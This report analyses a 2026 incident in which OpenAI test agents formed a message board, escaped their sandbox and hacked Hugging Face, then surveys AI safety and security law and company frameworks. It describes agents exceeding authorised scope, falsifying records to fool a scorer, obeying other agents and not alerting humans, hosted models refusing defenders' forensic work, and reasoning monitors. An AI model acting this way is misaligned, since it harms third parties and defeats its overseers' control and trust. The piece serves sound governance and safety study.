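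Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another on a shared internal service, which they turned into a message board. The agents then escaped through previously unknown software flaws and used passwords that people had left exposed online, along with more flaws, to get into Hugging Face's systems.

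*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the best account of the scale. It found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

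According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service.

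OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of those secrets belonged to the tool meant to detect intruders. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of meeting on the message board, although Hugging Face thought they had come to steal the answers. The agents thought an automated scorer might read their records and disqualify them for cheating, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks without the attack.

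### Who knew what

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but different people had different parts of the story:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents leave one another messages and reach the internet | An internal team that sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
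| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | The leaders of the security response, who don't know what the message board means |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart, and the tests resume | The people who approve it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI responds |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out | Hugging Face, which doesn't know whose agents they are |
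| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that the intrusion had come from its own test.

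The response on 5 July was competent security work. Staff took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. This might well have been enough against a human intruder, but the trouble came from the model, and OpenAI started thousands of new copies of it two days later. These agents, which OpenAI says had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, were on the internet again in about a day.

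An alignment researcher who knew about the message board would probably have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone kept looking for other agents, and whether the next batch would do the same. The internal team had seen the behaviour in May, and the on-call staff had correctly identified it in June, but no rule required them to tell whoever approved the restart.

### Models that refused to help the defenders

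Hugging Face had a different problem with divided responsibility when its staff investigated a security incident. They first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models hosted by other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they had to include real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly downloadable weights, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also avoided sending the stolen passwords to another company.

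A provider's misuse team could have counted those refusals as successes, since the requests contained attack code. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. That is sensible for a technology company, but the hospital would do better to ask its supplier in advance how the hospital's security staff can prove who they are during an emergency.

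The agents came from a leading developer that had turned off the safeguards itself, for a legitimate purpose. When Hugging Face published that account, it suspected that a malicious person was using either a jailbroken commercial model or a downloaded one.

### Weak walls, a bad model or bad decisions

Some people see the incident mainly as a failure of containment. "You have to be able to contain it," Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, told Scientific American. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise thought that known security techniques would have prevented the break-in. The best evidence for this view is that within days OpenAI had cut off most of the test environment's network access and removed the shared service from it. Nobody could have repaired the flaws in advance because they were new, but removing the service earlier would have kept the agent from escaping through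 it.

Containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, thought the answer was simple. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) describes an AI that had "gone rogue" only to achieve the objective it had been given. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made a similar point in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), saying that the models had followed their goal in an unexpected way and showed no sign of scheming.

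Both were speaking within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, and later evidence has weakened their case. Wijk and colleagues found that the model did not follow OpenAI's instructions, which told agents to use only the specified weakness. Many agents also recognised that they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. This was misalignment, though Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that it was milder than a model secretly pursuing a goal of its own, because the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

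OpenAI accepts that description and attributes part of the behaviour to how it trained the agents. In some training tasks, the tools that agents needed were missing or broken, and the training rewarded agents that got round the problem by tampering with their surroundings. Such tampering became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI also found that agents took orders from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

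More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. In the few cases where an agent considered it, the reasons for not doing so included that reporting wasn't its task and that it saw no way to report, though OpenAI could have provided one.

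The third explanation is bad decisions by people. Axios reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the timing of events "the interesting part". OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the summary it published the same day goes further, saying they "should have".

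In OpenAI's defence, the alert on 27 June was about agents doing what looked like hacking during a hacking test. On-call staff must see many such alerts, and stopping a test for each one would be expensive. This defence is much weaker for the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal service and caused an outage.

As with Anthropic's incidents, these explanations are compatible. Containment probably matters most for preventing a repeat, but the decisions matter most for assigning responsibility. A company can't expect to know every flaw in its software or every tendency of a new model, but by 7 July people at OpenAI had seen evidence of both. Of the three, only the authority rule directly identifies the people who could have acted on that evidence.

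### An inquiry with borders

The inquiries that followed kept security and alignment separate. OpenAI brought in advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Nobody outside the company had the job of examining its decisions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those decisions itself, and that its safety committees, one of them at board level, have reviewed the investigation.

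A common criticism is that OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that METR and Redwood Research looked only at the days around the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and that almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, how much damage the agents did, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

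OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although it had taken part in the attack and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement in drafting and editing.

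None of this makes the investigators' findings about the agents unreliable. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and published an unflattering report of its own alongside theirs. The investigators also contradicted a widespread belief about why the agents attacked. But a reader who wants to know why the test kept running in June, or who approved the restart in July, has to rely on OpenAI's account. An organization under investigation should not decide which questions are in scope, even if it answers the permitted questions honestly.

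### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies are easier to judge beside the failures they address:

| What went wrong | Remedy | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | Stronger isolation, with independent layers of network control | Security |
| New flaws appeared faster than staff could find them | Continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's own test environments | Security |
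| Training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles | Graders that judge how an agent did a task, and rewards for stopping when a task is broken | Alignment |
| Agents obeyed other agents | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Alignment |
| Staff let the June test continue | Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Escalation authority |
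| Warnings didn't reach the people who needed them | Set triggers for raising an alarm, a list of teams that must respond, and clear rights to stop or restart a test | Escalation authority |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change because staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on who decides how severe an alert is.

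One remedy belongs in all three groups. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitors check for signs of misalignment, such as cheating, and alert researchers and security engineers, who can end the experiment. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, and future agents may reveal less in their reasoning.

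OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means that the most dangerous copies of a model may be inside the company, where developers remove these protections to find out what the model can do.

### Who answers for it

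Legal responsibility is less clear. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988 after a student, Robert Morris, released it as an experiment.

Morris was convicted without proof that he wanted to cause damage, because he meant his program to enter other people's computers. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's, and that difference matters to a court. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime is to "knowingly hack a website". The agents could be said to have hacked knowingly, but they can't be prosecuted, and OpenAI, which can be, apparently didn't know. A law based on intent could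 therefore leave nobody liable, which is a good reason not to use intent alone to decide who must prevent such harm or pay for it.

Without waiting for a court, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, attorneys general can demand the records of what staff decided on 27 June and 7 July.

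## How governments, laws and companies divide the work

Attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong. Governments also pass laws that specify what companies must prevent, and run institutes that test AI models before release. Each law and each institute's mandate covers some harms and leaves out others, so a change in wording can determine whether anyone works on a problem.

### Britain takes bias out of its institute's remit

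Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

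Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle (2025) more or less claimed this ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, saying that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". But the institute's work did change, at least on bias. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had looked at how AI could reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics. By December its director was describing a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).

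Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the public expected this of such a body. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and Kyle's department would deal with bias through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

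A reasonable argument for the narrower remit is that one institute can't study everything, and a chemist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent has no special skill in detecting discrimination. The weak point is Kyle's alternative, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who are developing remedies for bias. The letter didn't assign anyone the separate job of testing the leading models for bias before release, with access that companies have agreed to give.

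Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms that the AI Security Institute was dropping from its work. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute examining military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

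The AI Security Institute still focuses on the risk of AI running amok, contrary to Meyer's report at the time that it no longer seemed to. Kyle's letter had said that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. In 2025 it built a benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves, and tried out ways to detect models that hide their abilities during tests. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. It has also kept some of its work on society. More than 76,000 people took part in its study of how AI persuades, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on societal impacts.

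Most of this is AI safety as many researchers use the term. The "security" in the institute's name mainly means national security, and protecting AI systems from attackers is only part of its work. Kyle's letter describes a different body, the National Cyber Security Centre, as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". A hospital worried about leaks from its assistant would therefore do better to start with the Centre.

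### Two new names for the American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Carvao (2025) thought this moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation, but MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In 2026 the name changed again, to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

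The centre's current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, supports both readings. The centre still arranges voluntary tests with companies, as MacKenzie expected, but it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has a commercial mission to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which would be odd for a safety institute. The remit's opening duties closely match those that SSTI, an American non-profit, reported in June 2025.

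| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Models that act against people's intentions | Alignment, control and autonomy | Not in the written remit |
| Bias | Outside its focus | Not in the written remit |
| Protection of AI systems | Research on safeguards and data poisoning | Security guidelines, and a search for backdoors in rival countries' models |
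| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |

The second row matters most after the break-in at Hugging Face. The American centre's remit does not require it to find out why agents that were supposed to work alone organised an attack. Its staff have gone a little beyond that remit, since their blog includes a post about agents that cheat on evaluations.

It is unclear how much the remit matters in practice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more prominence and money.

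Security agencies now do the most sensitive testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the models are released to selected partners. The federation wants outside research centres to check the process because nobody with the relevant expertise is currently in a position to catch a mistake.

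Secrecy is easier to defend for a hacking test than for most safety tests, because a published benchmark could help attackers. But outsiders can't read the general testing rules either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 and had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

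### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the work more carefully than either institute does. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients. These duties would cover the hospital's assistant if it rated how urgently emergency patients needed a doctor, but not if it only booked appointments.

| Article | What it requires | Field |
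|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Safety |
| 10, data | Check training and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination | Bias |
| 14, human oversight | Let a person understand, overrule and stop the system | Safety and governance |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, cope with errors, and resist outsiders who try to alter the system | Safety and security |
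| 17, quality management | Set out which managers and staff are responsible for what | Governance |

The hospital's supplier has a separate duty to look for bias, even if no one considers it a safety problem. Article 15 covers both safety and security but treats them differently. Its robustness requirements cover errors and faults, while its cybersecurity requirements cover attacks by "unauthorised third parties" and specifically mention data poisoning. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction between accidents and attacks. A supplier can't meet both sets of requirements with one test.

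The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is the easiest of these to neglect, but a nurse who can see that a rating is wrong and isn't allowed to change it provides little oversight.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage. A second group, mainly AI in products that already have their own safety laws, has until August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

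The content of the main duties stayed the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents this as a strength, saying the changes help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The delay still affects patients, because until December 2027 the AI Act won't require anyone to check the triage assistant's data for bias, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

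### Europe's code for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the hospital rents, and these have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

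The code's chapter on these models is called "Safety and Security", but it has separate commitments for each. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it. Commitment 6 covers security measures that prevent theft or unauthorised release of the model. A developer has to state which attackers its security should withstand, including outsiders and its own staff.

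The exemption from Commitment 6 shows why the code needs both security and safety measures. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little. The safety measures still matter, since the model's owner can also use it to cause harm.

The two commitments overlap when a model might copy itself out of the company. That would be a loss of control, which is a safety problem, but the code treats it as an insider threat and calls for barriers around the model, such as isolated machines. The problem therefore goes to people who know how to build barriers, and they need to hear from the people who study how models behave. That communication failed at OpenAI before the restart on 7 July.

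Commitment 8 divides responsibility into four jobs: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it happens. Oversight typically belongs to a board committee, and checking to internal auditors. Developers must also give these people enough money, staff and information, so appointing a responsible executive without providing these resources would breach the commitment.

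Bias is much less prominent in the code, which names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide what those are. The detailed European duty on bias is therefore the one for high-risk systems, and it won't apply until December 2027.

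### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Examples of these risks include help with weapons, serious cyberattacks by an AI acting alone and escape from human control (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers must also describe how they protect their models from theft or tampering.

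Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. One patient's overdose and a biased triage rating both fall far below this threshold, so they are left to other laws.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

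- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

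California's rule on reporting stolen model weights is strange from a security specialist's point of view. Companies must describe their defences against theft, but they don't have to report a theft under this rule until somebody gets hurt. If a foreign government copied a leading model's weights and used them quietly, the loss could be enormous and the developer still wouldn't have to report it under this rule. The European code doesn't require an injury. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and explicitly includes stolen weights.

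New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which begins at about the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

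The audit is the most important difference between the three. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but someone first has to notice the violation. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outside group can spot a missing document, but it usually takes an auditor with access to the company to tell whether the company's protection against theft matches its description.

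### How the companies divide their own frameworks

These laws rely heavily on policies that the companies write themselves. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all distinguish between protecting a model's weights and preventing its harmful use. The companies revise these policies often. The table describes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of September 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of February 2026.

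| Company | Protecting the weights | Preventing harm by the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security goals | Separate goals for safeguards against misuse and for alignment | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Security controls | Separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee |
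| Google DeepMind | Levels of protection against theft | Measures before deployment, with a safety case | An internal governance body |

The separation affects how strongly a company protects a model against theft. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends stronger protection for a model that could greatly speed up AI research than for one that could give some help with weapons. A single danger score would hide this difference, because the company can monitor how customers use a model on its own service but not how a thief uses a stolen copy.

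OpenAI's framework also separates danger during development from danger after release. At its "Critical" level, a model needs safeguards while the company is still building it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. The Midas Project's complaint the next month was also about Astra models. If the complaint is right, OpenAI acted on the cybersecurity part of its policy but neglected a promise about loss of control.

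Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave the final decision to people inside the company. A company can also change its policy. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its protections fell behind, so Dario Amodei's decision to delay training that November was voluntary. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives these promises some legal force but also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

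### Who would hear about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI discovered on 19–20 July 2026 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, the main reporting rules would have worked like this:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 4 August | No, according to the state |
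| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI to New York | 72 hours, or 23 July | No, because it was not yet in force |
| European code of practice | OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 25 July | Arguable |
| European data protection law | Hugging Face to a data protection authority | 72 hours after Hugging Face learned of the breach | Only if it put personal data at risk |
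| White House demand of October 2026 | Any AI company to the government and those affected | Immediately | No, because it came later |

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, although escape from human control is one of the risks SB 53 names. The law's wording helps explain this answer, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

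Deception was the most plausible remaining ground. Some agents had falsified records, but they did so during a hacking test, mainly to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether that test was "designed to elicit" deception and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk.

The European position is unclear for a different reason. The AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore fall partly inside and partly outside the Act, depending on which model an agent was using.

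None of these deadlines would have made the public announcement faster, because OpenAI told Hugging Face as soon as it knew and went public on 21 July. Earlier reports would have been more useful. By 5 July agents had taken administrator control of a service inside OpenAI, but they had not harmed any outsider or injured anyone, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal a problem before it kills anyone. SB 53 does make large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these describe expected risks, so they can't replace a report that agents have just taken over a server.

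OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models, and stronger cybersecurity during development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would struggle to afford them. That is a reason to limit the rules to the largest developers, as SB 53 already does, rather than reject them.

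### An incident with no break-in

Anthropic next disclosed a kind of incident that most security rules would miss. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

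The model used the form as any member of the public could, and the harm came from what it wrote, so a security team looking for intruders would have found little. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A police force that receives a false tip in a murder case needs to know much sooner, before detectives spend weeks on it or question an innocent person.

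The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up that autumn, responded with the broadest reporting demand so far. It said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The demand avoids the boundary problem because it applies whether an incident concerns security or safety, and whether or not anyone was hurt. But the statement didn't define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it didn't explain what would happen to a company that didn't report one. Without a definition, a company could report every odd output or almost nothing and claim to have complied either way.

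### Clear owners or gaps?

The worst gaps in these rules come from applying a test for one kind of failure to another, or from dropping a subject without reassigning it, rather than from having separate duties. California has a gap on stolen weights because the state applied a safety test, whether anyone was injured, to a security failure. The European code covers the same theft with a separate security commitment and its own deadline. Britain has a gap on bias because it removed the subject from one body without giving another body the same job. The AI Act sets separate duties for bias, accuracy, cybersecurity and oversight, which is clearer than one general duty to be "safe" because a supplier has to show what it did about each.

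Dividing the work causes trouble when an incident has to be reported to several authorities. Suppose an intruder gets into the hospital's systems in 2028, copies patient records and alters the data behind the triage assistant, and a patient is seriously harmed. In the European Union, the hospital would have 72 hours to report the breach to a data protection authority, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The assistant's supplier would have up to 15 days to report the injury to a different authority under the AI Act. If the assistant counted as a medical device, the supplier would report the injury under the medical device rules instead. Each authority could handle its part correctly without anyone noticing that the same intrusion caused both the breach and the injury.

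A single reporting office would solve much of this without merging the duties. The hospital could describe the incident once, and the office could pass the report to every authority with a reason to act. The office would need to accept reports before anyone knew the cause.

There is little evidence so far on whether companies would report honestly to such an office. California is due to start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Europe's duties for high-risk systems have no track record yet. Official counts will leave out incidents that fall below every threshold, and most of what the public knows about those incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.
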